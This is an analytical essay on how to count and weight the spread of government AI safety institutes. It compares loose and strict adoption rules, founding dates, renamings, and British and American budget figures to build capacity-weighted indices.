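# Capacity-weighted indices for counting the spread of AI safety institutes

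## AI safety institutes and the ways policies spread

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body with a mandate to test or study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) listed seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to one: Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Some of these bodies have other names. The EU has an AI Office, France has an AI Evaluation Center, and Singapore gave the job to its existing Digital Trust Centre.

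The usual measure of the spread of AI safety institutes is the adoption count, the number of jurisdictions that have an institute at a given date. Each jurisdiction adds one, whatever the size of its institute. As of 2024, Britain had committed £100 million until 2030 and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million for 2024/25 and around a dozen staff. The British money covers more years, so the annual gap is narrower than the totals suggest, but the two efforts were still clearly unequal, and each added one to the count. Canada also added one, although it had announced funding and given no public update since.

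Researchers use counts of AI safety institutes to work out why the policy spreads. Governments may have learned from what the first institutes achieved, or they may have set up their own because other governments had one. If many of the later institutes are very small, a count that gives each of them the same weight as the British one could lead researchers to the wrong explanation.

### What the institutes do

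The UK's AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and made permanent on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government's press release from that day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, describes the institute's task as testing new "frontier" models (the most capable general-purpose systems at the time) before and after their release. The risks it mentions range from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

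Araujo and colleagues concentrate on the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they call the first wave, and find three features in common.

All three are technical bodies inside government. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the American one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Japanese one to an agency under the economy ministry. Their core staff are researchers. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, who pioneered a now standard method of training models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, another well-known safety researcher. Being part of government probably helped the institutes get access to unreleased models, since a company that refuses a request may later face legislation.

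The institutes also share a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. Existing ministries remain responsible for AI policy on hospitals, schools and labour markets.

The last feature the institutes share is that they have no regulatory powers. They cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a launch, so they depend on agreements such as those the American institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Araujo and colleagues think this lack of powers kept the institutes small, quick and out of political fights. But it also lets companies withhold access. Journalists reported in 2024 that companies had not given the British institute the access it expected, though the institute denied this. The EU AI Office is the exception among the seven because it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as evaluating models.

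The institutes' central activity is the safety evaluation, which tests what a model can do in areas where it might cause harm. The early British evaluations tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or could carry out sequences of actions on their own. They also tested how easily users could get round the models' safeguards. Evaluations contribute to the three functions that Araujo and colleagues describe. They make up a large part of the institutes' research, supply material for technical standards, and give governments something specific to cooperate on.

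However, the three institutes had done very different amounts of this work by the autumn of 2024. Only the British institute had published substantial evaluation results. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would adopt tests built by others. All three have all the common features, so a definition based on those features can be used to decide which institutes to list, but it is a poor guide to how much testing they do.

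### How policies travel between governments

Araujo and colleagues suggest that the AI safety institute may be the first model of AI governance that several governments have adopted in much the same form, but they do not try to explain why. Political scientists study such questions as policy diffusion, which happens when the earlier choices of some governments systematically influence the decisions of others. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett define it in roughly these terms in *Introduction*, the opening article of a 2006 symposium on the spread of liberal policies, and Gilardi (2012) starts from the same idea in *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the field. In one case from that survey, Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens without removing its own name, which is hard to explain except by diffusion.

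In most cases influence is harder to establish, because several governments can do the same thing in the same year after one event alarms them all, without influencing each other. A cluster of adoptions is therefore a reason to look for diffusion, but it doesn't prove it. For AI safety institutes, there is at least some direct evidence of influence. Araujo and colleagues trace all three first-wave institutes to the British preparations for the Bletchley summit. On launch day, Singapore's minister also endorsed the principle that governments should be able to test frontier models and agreed to build testing tools with Britain.

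Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett (2007), in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, group explanations of how governments influence one another's policies into four theories. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, test the same four on the spread of smoking restrictions among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000.

**Learning** means adopting or changing a policy because of evidence about how it worked elsewhere. Shipan and Volden compare it to a child who sees somebody touch a hot burner and decides not to. The evidence can also be about votes, since politicians want to know whether a reform made anyone lose an election.

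**Emulation**, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, means adopting a policy because others have it and it seems the proper thing to do, without regard to its results. Their example is a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Emulation differs from learning in that the adopter pays attention to who acted rather than to the action and its consequences.

**Competition** can delay or speed up the spread of a policy, depending on its economic effects. A town may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants until its neighbour does, because it could lose diners to that neighbour. With taxes on mobile capital, a government may quickly match its rivals' tax cuts to keep investment from leaving.

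**Coercion** is pressure from a more powerful body. American states raised their drinking ages because they would otherwise have lost federal highway funds. Scholars disagree about whether coercion counts as diffusion. Gilardi would in principle exclude it because an order from above differs from influence between equals, and Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus on only the other three mechanisms.

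Coercion looks the least likely of the four mechanisms to explain the spread of the institutes, since Britain offered partnerships at its launch and made no threats. Competition is more plausible, because the Japanese institute's stated aims include strengthening the country's business environment, and a government might also want a say in standards that its own companies will have to meet. The main dispute is between learning and emulation. The United States announced its institute in the same week as Britain, before the British institute had tested anything under that name, so the American decision was not based on evidence of how a safety institute had performed.

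### Adopting the form without the work

A government that wants to look like its peers needs an institute that others will recognise, but not necessarily one that can test a model. Creating an institute in name without the means to do its stated work is called symbolic adoption, an idea with a long history in sociology.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its offices, posts and programmes) from what its people do all day. They argue that many formal structures spread because a society comes to regard them as the modern and responsible way to handle a problem, rather than because they coordinate work well, as older theories held. An organisation that adopts such structures gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. For instance, once experts had defined research and development as a recognised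 activity, organisations came under pressure to have an R&D unit.

The second half of the argument is that the accepted form, once adopted, often fits badly with practical needs. An organisation would work less well if it enforced the form strictly, but would lose support if it openly dropped it. So managers keep the formal chart and let daily work differ from it. They also avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith".

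This could happen with AI safety institutes. Summits and an international network give each participating country a reason to have a body that can represent it, and a small office with the right name can do that. It is hard to tell from outside whether a body does more. Singapore, for example, redirected an existing centre towards safety and evaluations, and in 2024 Araujo and colleagues could not find enough information to say whether the centre had become an institute of the British type.

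A small institute is not necessarily a symbolic one, though, because new agencies usually start small. Japan's plan to rely on tests from abroad may be a sensible division of labour, and an institute should be judged on the work it has promised to do, which in Japan's case excludes original research. Symbolic adoption is also different from emulation. A government could emulate Britain purely out of rivalry for status and still build real capacity by spending lavishly. Another could learn from the British results, conclude that one good laboratory is enough for everybody, and open only a small liaison office. Data on capacity can therefore make emulation or learning a more likely explanation, but deciding between them also requires evidence about motives and timing.

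### The S-shaped curve

When researchers plot an adoption count over time, they often get a curve shaped like a stretched S. A few pioneers adopt, then the pace quickens, then it slackens as the supply of remaining candidates runs out. The simplest textbook model of this has one line:

new adoptions per year = b × N × (M − N) / M

Here N is the number of jurisdictions that have already adopted, M is the number that might ever adopt, and b measures how strongly existing adopters influence the rest. With invented values of M = 30 and b = 0.5, the model gives 1.35 new adopters a year when 3 jurisdictions have adopted, 3.75 when 15 have, and 1.35 again when 27 have. Growth is slow at first because there are few examples to follow, and it slows again near the end because few jurisdictions are left to adopt.

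The formula does not identify what b consists of, but researchers still look for mechanisms in such curves because different mechanisms should differ in their timing. Shipan and Volden expect imitation to act almost at once and then fade, because a city that wants to resemble a leader either copies its latest law soon or moves on to copying something else. They expect learning to last longer, because it can take years to see whether a law works and the evidence stays useful. Their data on smoking laws fit this prediction, with the effect of imitation fading sooner than that of learning.

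Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), whose theory of norms Gilardi summarises, argue that the steep middle of the curve begins once about a third of potential adopters have accepted a new norm. Until then, governments have to be persuaded to adopt it. Afterwards a "cascade" sets in, and governments without the policy have to explain themselves. This threshold is hard to apply to AI safety institutes because it depends on which governments count as potential adopters. Seven adopters are just over a third of twenty candidates but less than 4 percent of all the world's states. The curve is also incomplete, or right-censored, because some governments have not adopted yet and nobody knows which of them will.

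A worse problem, which Gilardi documents, is that researchers have interpreted much the same indicator as evidence of different mechanisms. Many studies use the number of earlier adopters to measure the strength of a norm, and so interpret its effect as emulation. Brooks, in work on pension privatisation, used the share of countries in a region that had already privatised and interpreted its effect as learning. Basinger and Hallerberg used the average tax rate of other countries and interpreted its effect as competition.

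### Whether a government adopts, and how much

Part of the difficulty is what N includes. Shipan and Volden code each city as 0 until the year it passes a law and as 1 in that year, after which the city leaves the data. Their category of restrictions in government buildings includes both outright bans and rules that only set aside areas for smokers. They chose broad categories because the possible variations were nearly endless. That choice is reasonable for studying whether a city acts at all, but the resulting data cannot show how strict the city's law is.

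They do use a weight when measuring the opportunity to learn, which they define as the share of a state's population that lives in cities with the law. They reason that a law in a large city affects more restaurants and more people, and so gives others more to observe. Counting cities instead produced largely similar results. This suggests that weighting may not overturn a finding, though the weight here was the size of the city and did not reflect the strictness of the law.

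Researchers who have measured formal adoption separately from substance have found that the two do not change together. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), again in Gilardi's summary, found that countries tend to strengthen labour rights when they trade heavily with partners that protect those rights well, and that the effect is stronger on their laws than on how they apply them.

The number of institutes could grow much faster than their combined technical staff. Suppose one government opens an institute with 100 technical staff, and over the next two years four others open institutes with 5 each. The adoption count rises from 1 to 5, while the number of people able to test a model rises only from 100 to 120. A researcher who had only the count would try to explain why the policy spread so quickly, but with the staff figures would want to know why nobody had tried to match the first institute.

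A government's decisions to open an institute and to fund it seriously can have different causes and come at different times. It may open an institute because its allies have one, and decide to fund it seriously only later, after seeing the results of evaluations elsewhere. The adoption count records only the opening. It does not change when funding later increases, or when an institute loses its money and researchers but stays open.

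## Which bodies count as institutes, and from what date

An adoption count needs a rule for which bodies to include and a rule for the date on which each one enters the count. Official names are little help in deciding which bodies to include. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* calls the same new German body an "AI Safety Institute" in its headline and an "AI Security Institute" in its opening sentence. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses a third name that combines the two. It is safer to decide by mandate, as in the definition of an institute.

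In the 2024 Seoul Statement of Intent, which Pralle and colleagues quote, governments agreed to describe the institutes' role more broadly, as facilitating "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". Because of the "and/or", an office that only writes guidance would qualify, and many digital ministries could claim to have one.

### Three starting dates

A researcher can date an institute from its announcement, its formal founding or its first work. Germany's institute began work before it was formally announced. On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council decided to establish it. In early August a spokesperson for the digital ministry reportedly confirmed that a "nucleus", which draws on the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, was already operational. The formal announcement came on 31 August. The government has still not settled the institute's permanent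 legal form, so in one sense it has not yet been founded. Pralle and colleagues discuss a federally owned limited company as one option. All of these events happened in 2026, so a year-end count is the same whichever date one picks, but a monthly count would be more sensitive to the choice.

Sources disagree on the year the American institute was founded. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) dates it to November 2023, and MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* traces it to President Biden's executive order of that year. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* puts its creation in 2024, together with that of an industry consortium. No founding statute exists to settle the date. A House committee advanced a bill to put the body into law only in June 2026, according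 to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of a government department, so a test that required its own act of parliament would exclude it too. "Founding" therefore has to include administrative acts, such as a ministerial decision or an order that gives an existing office the task.

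The date of first work is the hardest of the three to establish, because institutes seldom announce that they have started. The British institute's staff started as a taskforce, and the first clear sign of work by the American institute is its two agreements with AI companies in August 2024, nine months after the institute was announced.

Announcements are easy to find and date, but some are only promises. In the autumn of 2024, Canada had announced funding for an institute but had not set one up. It had done so by February 2025, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) listed the institute as existing. If the plan had fallen through, a count based on announcements would still have included it.

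The best date depends on the question. The date of the decision or announcement suits a study of why governments set up institutes, because that is when another government's example could have influenced them. A measure of how much testing the world can do should count each institute from the date its testers start work.

### The dated list

The table lists thirteen jurisdictions by date of announcement. A dagger marks a commonly cited date that still needs checking against the founding documents and is therefore too uncertain to support findings about exact months.

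| Jurisdiction | Body | Announced | Formally set up | First sign of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute, earlier AI Safety Institute | November 2023 (taskforce: April 2023) | 2 November 2023 | 2023, as a taskforce† |
| United States | CAISSI, earlier CAISI and AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Late 2023 or 2024 | August 2024 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | December 2023† | February 2024† | By autumn 2024 |
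| European Union | AI Office | January 2024† | February 2024† | By autumn 2024 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | April 2024† | November 2024† | Unclear |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, with a new mandate | May 2024† | May 2024† | Unclear |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | May 2024† | November 2024† | Unclear |
| France | AI Evaluation Center, then a national institute | 2024 (national institute: January 2025†) | January 2025† | Unclear |
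| India | AI Safety Institute | January 2025† | Unclear | Unclear |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | February 2025 | No testing of its own by June 2025 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | November 2025† | Early 2026† | Unclear |
| Germany | AI Safety and Security Institute | June 2026 | Permanent form undecided | Early August 2026 |
| Malaysia | AI Safety Institute | July 2026† | Unclear | Unclear |

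Malaysia is the latest addition. On a single day, its government launched a national AI company under the digital ministry, said the company would act as the country's AI security institute, and announced a separate Malaysian AI Safety Institute to run safety assessments and tests. It is unclear how the two will divide the work. Malaysia adds one to the count either way, because the count is of jurisdictions.

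The same rule applies to Britain, which has since announced a new laboratory to follow emerging AI threats, from cyberattacks to biological risks. TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* reports that the government describes it as the first institution of its kind in the world. The laboratory does not change the adoption count, however large it becomes, because Britain was already on the list.

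### Regulators, networks and borrowed centres

The EU AI Office is a regulator as well as an evaluator, but the definition doesn't exclude regulators, so it belongs on the list. Someone counting only institutes that follow the British model could reasonably leave it out, because that model has no regulatory powers. The German government makes the same distinction, and plans a non-regulatory institute to complement the AI Office. Leaving the Office out lowers every total from 2024 onwards by one.

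China's case is more difficult. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founders launched it alongside the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. It mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. Several of its members evaluate models, but in June 2025 the association itself showed few signs of taking on such work.

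A rule that excluded CnAISDA for being a network would also exclude several other institutes. Singer and colleagues point out that Canada, France and India also built theirs by combining existing organisations, and the German nucleus is a similar arrangement. Two better reasons to doubt that CnAISDA qualifies are that it does no testing of its own and that its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Its leaders say that they have the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but whether that makes it "government-backed" depends on how strictly the term is read.

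Singapore's Digital Trust Centre counts from the date it became the country's AI safety institute, not the date it opened. Using the opening date would make Singapore appear to have had an AI safety institute before Britain did.

A government can belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without having an institute. Kenya reportedly joined as a founding member in November 2024, although nobody has identified a Kenyan institute, and Australia was a member for about a year before it announced its institute. Membership is worth recording in a separate column because it shows that a government wants to take part in the talks, but it shouldn't count as an institute. Counting members would give a total of ten at the end of 2024, including Kenya and Australia.

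### New names for existing bodies

The American institute has changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) confirmed that it would stay within that agency. The new name dropped "safety", and the Secretary complained about censorship and regulation in the name of national security. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the institute's main role to be "more or less the same". Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the bill to make the institute permanent, took a similar view in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

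The second change, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the government's existing legal definition of AI, according to Space.com's article on how NASA is applying it, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The new name had appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* by 12 October.

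The second renaming barely changed the center's published tasks. MeriTalk printed six tasks in June 2025, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six, with "SI" in place of "AI" and vaguer wording about which NIST staff will help.

The first renaming changed the emphasis from that of 2023. CAISI's evaluations were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the body also had to defend American companies against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. But a body that tests whether models can help make weapons still has a mandate to test the risks of advanced AI, so it should be coded as one institute with one starting date and three successive names.

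Other renamed bodies should be treated the same way. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and the international network reportedly became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. A list compiled in 2026 by searching for "AI safety institute" would miss the two oldest institutes but include Malaysia's.

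### The count under a loose and a strict rule

Under the loose rule, a jurisdiction counts from the day its government, or a body that plausibly has its government's support, announces an institute. The strict rule requires that a formal act set the body up or gave it the task, that the body clearly belongs to or answers to the government, and that it is meant to test or research models itself.

The public evidence is too limited to decide whether several institutes meet these conditions. The strict count therefore has two versions, one without the doubtful cases and one with them. The totals are sums from the list above, not published figures.

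| Date | Loose rule | Strict rule, doubtful cases out | Strict rule, doubtful cases in |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| End of 2024 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| End of 2025 | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| Early November 2026 | 13 | 7 | 12 |

At the end of 2023 the doubtful case is the United States, whose founding year is disputed. At the end of 2024 the doubtful cases are Singapore and France. India joins them in 2025, and Australia and Malaysia in 2026. China fails the strict rule throughout. The lower figures under the strict rule are minimums, because nobody has shown that the doubtful institutes are inactive.

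The loose totals also depend on the dates chosen for Japan and France. Japan is in the 2023 figure because its prime minister reportedly announced the institute that December, and France is in the 2024 figure because of its evaluation centre. If Japan counts from its launch in February 2024 and France from its national institute in 2025, the series becomes 2, 7, 11 and 13. The later totals stay the same, but the early ones are so small that moving one country changes them a lot.

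The choice of rule has a larger effect on the shape of the curve. Under the loose rule, new adoptions per year from 2023 to 2026 are 3, 5, 3 and 2, which looks like an S-shaped curve starting to level off. Excluding the doubtful cases, the strict rule gives 1, 5, 0 and 1, a single burst in 2024 followed by almost nothing. Including them, it gives 2, 6, 1 and 3, so adoption slows in 2025 and then picks up again. The 2026 figures cover only about ten months, but researchers could still draw three different conclusions from the same thirteen bodies about whether the idea was spreading.

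### How other researchers' counts depend on coding

Casper and colleagues avoided some of these decisions by adding a middle category. They argue that governments that want evidence-based AI policy should first adopt rules and institutions that produce evidence, and they name fifteen such measures. The first is an institute that researches risks, evaluates systems and collects good practice for developers to follow. For each measure, they coded seven jurisdictions as "yes", "partial" or "no" as of February 2025, with an extra mark for measures that were only proposed. Canada, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States each got a "yes" for an institute. Brazil and China each got a "partial" with the proposal mark.

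The five clear cases in Casper and colleagues' table agree with the strict count. The codings differ on China, because CnAISDA launched in the same month as the table's snapshot, and the loose rule counts it in full. The table's middle category is useful for bodies of this kind, although Canada's new institute and the British one both got a plain "yes". The table is also incomplete, since it leaves out Japan, Singapore and France, which were all on the list of seven that Araujo and colleagues had published a few months earlier. The two lists share only four jurisdictions, mostly because Casper and colleagues chose to compare different places.

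Climate policy provides a much larger example. *Climate Policy Ambition* (Schaub, Tosun and colleagues, 2022) uses three well-known databases to count the climate policies of 44 countries in each year from 2000 to 2019. The first database covers formal legal acts, the second covers many kinds of climate policy, and the third covers mostly energy measures, some of them voluntary. On average, a country had 6.4 policies in a given year in the first database, 40.8 in the second and 44.9 in the third. In 2019 the United States had the most policies in the second and third databases, with 366 and 245, while Spain had the most in the first, with 33.

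All three databases show climate policy growing, but the database of laws agrees with the other two less than the overall correlations suggest. Across all countries and years, its correlation with them is between 0.4 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But the counts are running totals, which tend to rise in every country over time, and two rising series will correlate even if they have little else in common. When Schaub and colleagues compared countries within a single year, the correlations for the database of laws fell to between about 0.08 and 0.36, and many were not statistically significant. The other two databases still agreed closely, with correlations of around 0.8 or above.

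Lists of AI safety institutes can create the same illusion. The counts from any two lists will rise from 2023 onwards and look alike on a graph. The useful check is to compare the lists jurisdiction by jurisdiction at a fixed date, which takes a few minutes with only thirteen entries.

Schaub and colleagues also found that the databases recorded the end of policies poorly. Only the second database has end dates, and they are missing for 530 of its 881 repealed or replaced policies. The database of laws omits repealed laws, and the energy database does not give the year a measure ended. Without end dates, a count can show governments adopting a policy but not abandoning it.

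The list will also need a rule for removing institutes, and the American body is the most likely to need it. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), by November 2026 the body had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had reportedly asked the body's officials to report to it informally. The body stays on the list because the government has neither closed it nor withdrawn its mandate. If the government does either, the row should stay in the table with an end date so that the totals for earlier years remain correct.

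## Measuring budgets, technical staff and computing power

Reputable sources report the British AI Security Institute's funding as £66 million, £240 million or £360 million, but these figures cover different periods. The American center gets about $10 million a year, so a researcher who used a British figure without checking its dates could make the British institute look anywhere from 9 to 48 times as large.

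Figures for staff and computing power are also hard to compare. One institute reports its technical staff, while another reports all its employees. Britain publishes the value of the supercomputers its institute may use, but not how much time the institute gets on them. Each figure therefore needs a note of its date, the period it covers and what it includes before it goes into a capacity score.

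### Promised money and spent money

A budget figure can refer to a pledge, an appropriation or spending. A pledge is a government's announcement that it will provide money. An appropriation is money that a legislature has made available for a particular year. Spending comes later and can differ from both. American law adds another stage, authorisation, in which Congress permits funding for a programme up to a certain sum but does not provide it.

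The gap between appropriations and spending can be large. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, Congress appropriated $51.0 million for the agency's AI work in fiscal 2025, but the agency committed only $38.2 million of it. For fiscal 2026 Congress appropriated $56.0 million, and NIST expected to commit $70.0 million, partly by using money left over from the year before. A researcher would therefore calculate growth of 10 percent between the two years using appropriations, but 83 percent using commitments.

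Spending is the best basis for a capacity score, because an institute cannot test a model with money it has not yet received. But official accounts of spending usually appear a year or more late, so the most recent entries will have to use appropriations or official plans. Pledges belong in a separate column because, like announcement dates, they are still useful for studying motives.

### The British figures

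The £240 million dates from the Spending Review of June 2025, which set British government departments' budgets for several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. In October 2025 the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published the yearly split. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and then £60 million in each of the four years to 2029/30. The £240 million covers only those last four years.

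Readers can easily mistake the institute's £240 million for one year's funding. A column in Mint said the institute received that sum in 2025 and had an annual budget of about £66 million. Entering £240 million for 2025 would overstate that year's budget by a factor of about 3.6.

The yearly split also shows that the plan was a 9 percent cut in cash, from £66 million to £60 million a year, although the Spending Review announcement sounded like an increase. DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations. With inflation of 2 percent a year, a flat £60 million would buy in the last year of the period what £56.5 million buys in the first. The AI Security Institute still lists its funding as £66 million per financial year on its website.

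DSIT warned that its figures were a guide. It can move money between years and away from programmes that underspend, so the final accounts may differ from the plan.

In May 2026 *The New York Times* gave a third total, reporting that the government had backed the institute with £360 million, or about $480 million. That seems to be a cumulative figure, and it can't be converted to a yearly one without a start and end date. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million "until 2030". Spread over the seven years from 2023, that would come to about £14 million a year, less than a quarter of what the institute now gets. It is better to treat the £100 million as the taskforce's starting money than as a budget for the decade.

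On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the same sum four days before the annual Budget. The Treasury gave no period for the £120 million, although the same announcement gave another body, the AI Economics Institute, £23 million "over the next three years".

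The yearly value of the £120 million depends heavily on how many years it covers, which is not stated. The table assumes that the money comes on top of the planned £60 million a year and that the government spreads it evenly over the period.

| Assumed period for the £120 million | Extra per year | Yearly budget during that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 only | £120 million | £180 million |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40 million | £100 million |
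| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30 million | £90 million |

The £120 million should remain listed as a pledge until the government publishes a split. Even the lowest of these figures would raise the institute's yearly budget by half.

### The American figures

The American center's regular funding was $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (Fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.) Roll Call noted that the 2026 appropriation was for "up to" $10 million, so that year's figure is a maximum.

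The center also had some one-off money. In July 2024 the General Services Administration, which manages a government fund for modernising technology, announced another $10 million for the institute (*Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, 2024). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes this as a loan split across two years, and so puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million. If the center has to repay the loan, the extra $5 million in 2026 will reduce what it can spend later.

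In its fiscal 2027 budget submission, NIST asked to increase the center's funding by $16 million, from a base of $11 million to $27 million. In June 2026, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave the total as $28 million. The extra million probably comes from an adjustment for inflation. NIST requested $73.0 million for all its AI work, which is $17.0 million more than Congress provided in 2026 but only $16.1 million more than that amount after NIST adjusted it for inflation. Gates and Szakal, who work on budgets and planning at NIST, seem to have attributed the whole $17.0 million to the center.

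Congress had not decided on the request at that point. House members had proposed $725 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, close to the $729 million the agency wanted, but the center's share cannot be worked out from that total. In November 2026, a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still put the center's funding at $10 million a year.

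The $20 million figure comes from H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would make the center permanent. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. According to Transformer, a House rule limits how much a bill can authorise, and the limit in this case is $20 million. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the bill's supporters want to spend. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the center would need closer to $100 million a year. He had offered, then withdrawn, an amendment for that amount.

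A broader draft bill would go that far. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the bill would give the center $300 million over fiscal years 2027 to 2029, while Transformer reported $100 million for what appears to be the same bill. The two figures agree if Transformer's covers one year.

| Sum | Period | Stage by November 2026 | Use in a capacity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | Appropriated | Yes |
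| $10 million, once | Split over two years | Granted in 2024 | Yes, $5 million a year |
| $27 or $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | Not until Congress provides it |
| $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Bill approved in committee | No |
| $100 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2029 | Draft bill | No |

Journalists who compared the two countries' funding reported different ratios. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the British institute had almost six times the American center's funding, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the center got about one-eighth of the British budget. Both can be right, depending on which budget figures are compared. At $1.33 to the pound, the rate implied by The New York Times' conversion, £66 million is $88 million, or 5.9 times the center's $15 million. The planned £60 million for 2026/27 is $80 million, or 8 times $10 million. The other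 two pairings give ratios of 5.3 and 8.8. The British institute is clearly much better funded, but even for the two institutes with the best public data, the highest ratio is more than 50% larger than the lowest.

### The institute's money and its host's

Most institutes belong to a larger agency, so it is easy to mistake the agency's budget for the institute's. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House of Representatives asked for full funding in fiscal 2027, lists $1.85 billion that Congress had given NIST, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the center. Using the $55 million figure would overstate the center's budget by a factor of 5.5 and bring it close to the British one.

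An institute can also look poorer than it is because its host may provide offices, lawyers, recruitment and computer support from its general budget. The DSIT table covers only research and development money, so the £60 million leaves out any services the department funds in other ways. NIST has similar support staff. These costs are hard to estimate, and the simplest consistent rule is to exclude them for every institute.

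Some of an institute's budget goes to outside researchers. The British institute, for example, says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. Grants pay for safety research, but they do not add to the staff the institute can assign to a test. They therefore need a separate column that includes the period they cover.

The EU AI Office's budget also needs to be split between regulation and evaluation. Counting the whole budget as testing capacity would credit the Office twice for being a regulator, because the index scores its legal powers separately.

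### Putting budgets on a common yearly scale

When a government publishes an annual breakdown of a multi-year sum, as DSIT did, researchers should use it. Otherwise, they can divide the sum by the number of years, but this assumes even spending, and new institutes usually spend less at first because they still have to hire people.

Budgets also have to be converted to a common year, because the British fiscal year starts in April and the American one in October. For calendar year 2026, the British plans come to £61.5 million, which is one quarter of £66 million plus three quarters of £60 million. The American figure would be three quarters of the fiscal 2026 budget plus one quarter of the fiscal 2027 budget.

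Currency conversion matters more for poorer countries. Market exchange rates show what a budget can buy on the world market. Purchasing-power rates compare what money buys at home, and they make budgets in countries with low wages and prices look larger. Neither is quite right for an institute, which hires most of its staff locally but buys chips or cloud time at prices that differ little between countries. A mixed conversion handles this:

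comparable budget = s × (budget ÷ purchasing-power rate) + (1 − s) × (budget ÷ market rate)

Here s is the share of the budget that pays for staff, and both rates are in units of local currency per dollar. In an invented country where the market rate is 80 to the dollar and the purchasing-power rate is 20, an institute with 800 million in local currency has $10 million at the market rate and $40 million at the purchasing-power rate. If it spends 32 percent on staff, the mixed figure is $19.6 million. The 32 percent comes from the increase that NIST requested for the American center, in which salaries and benefits make up $5.1 million of $16.1 million.

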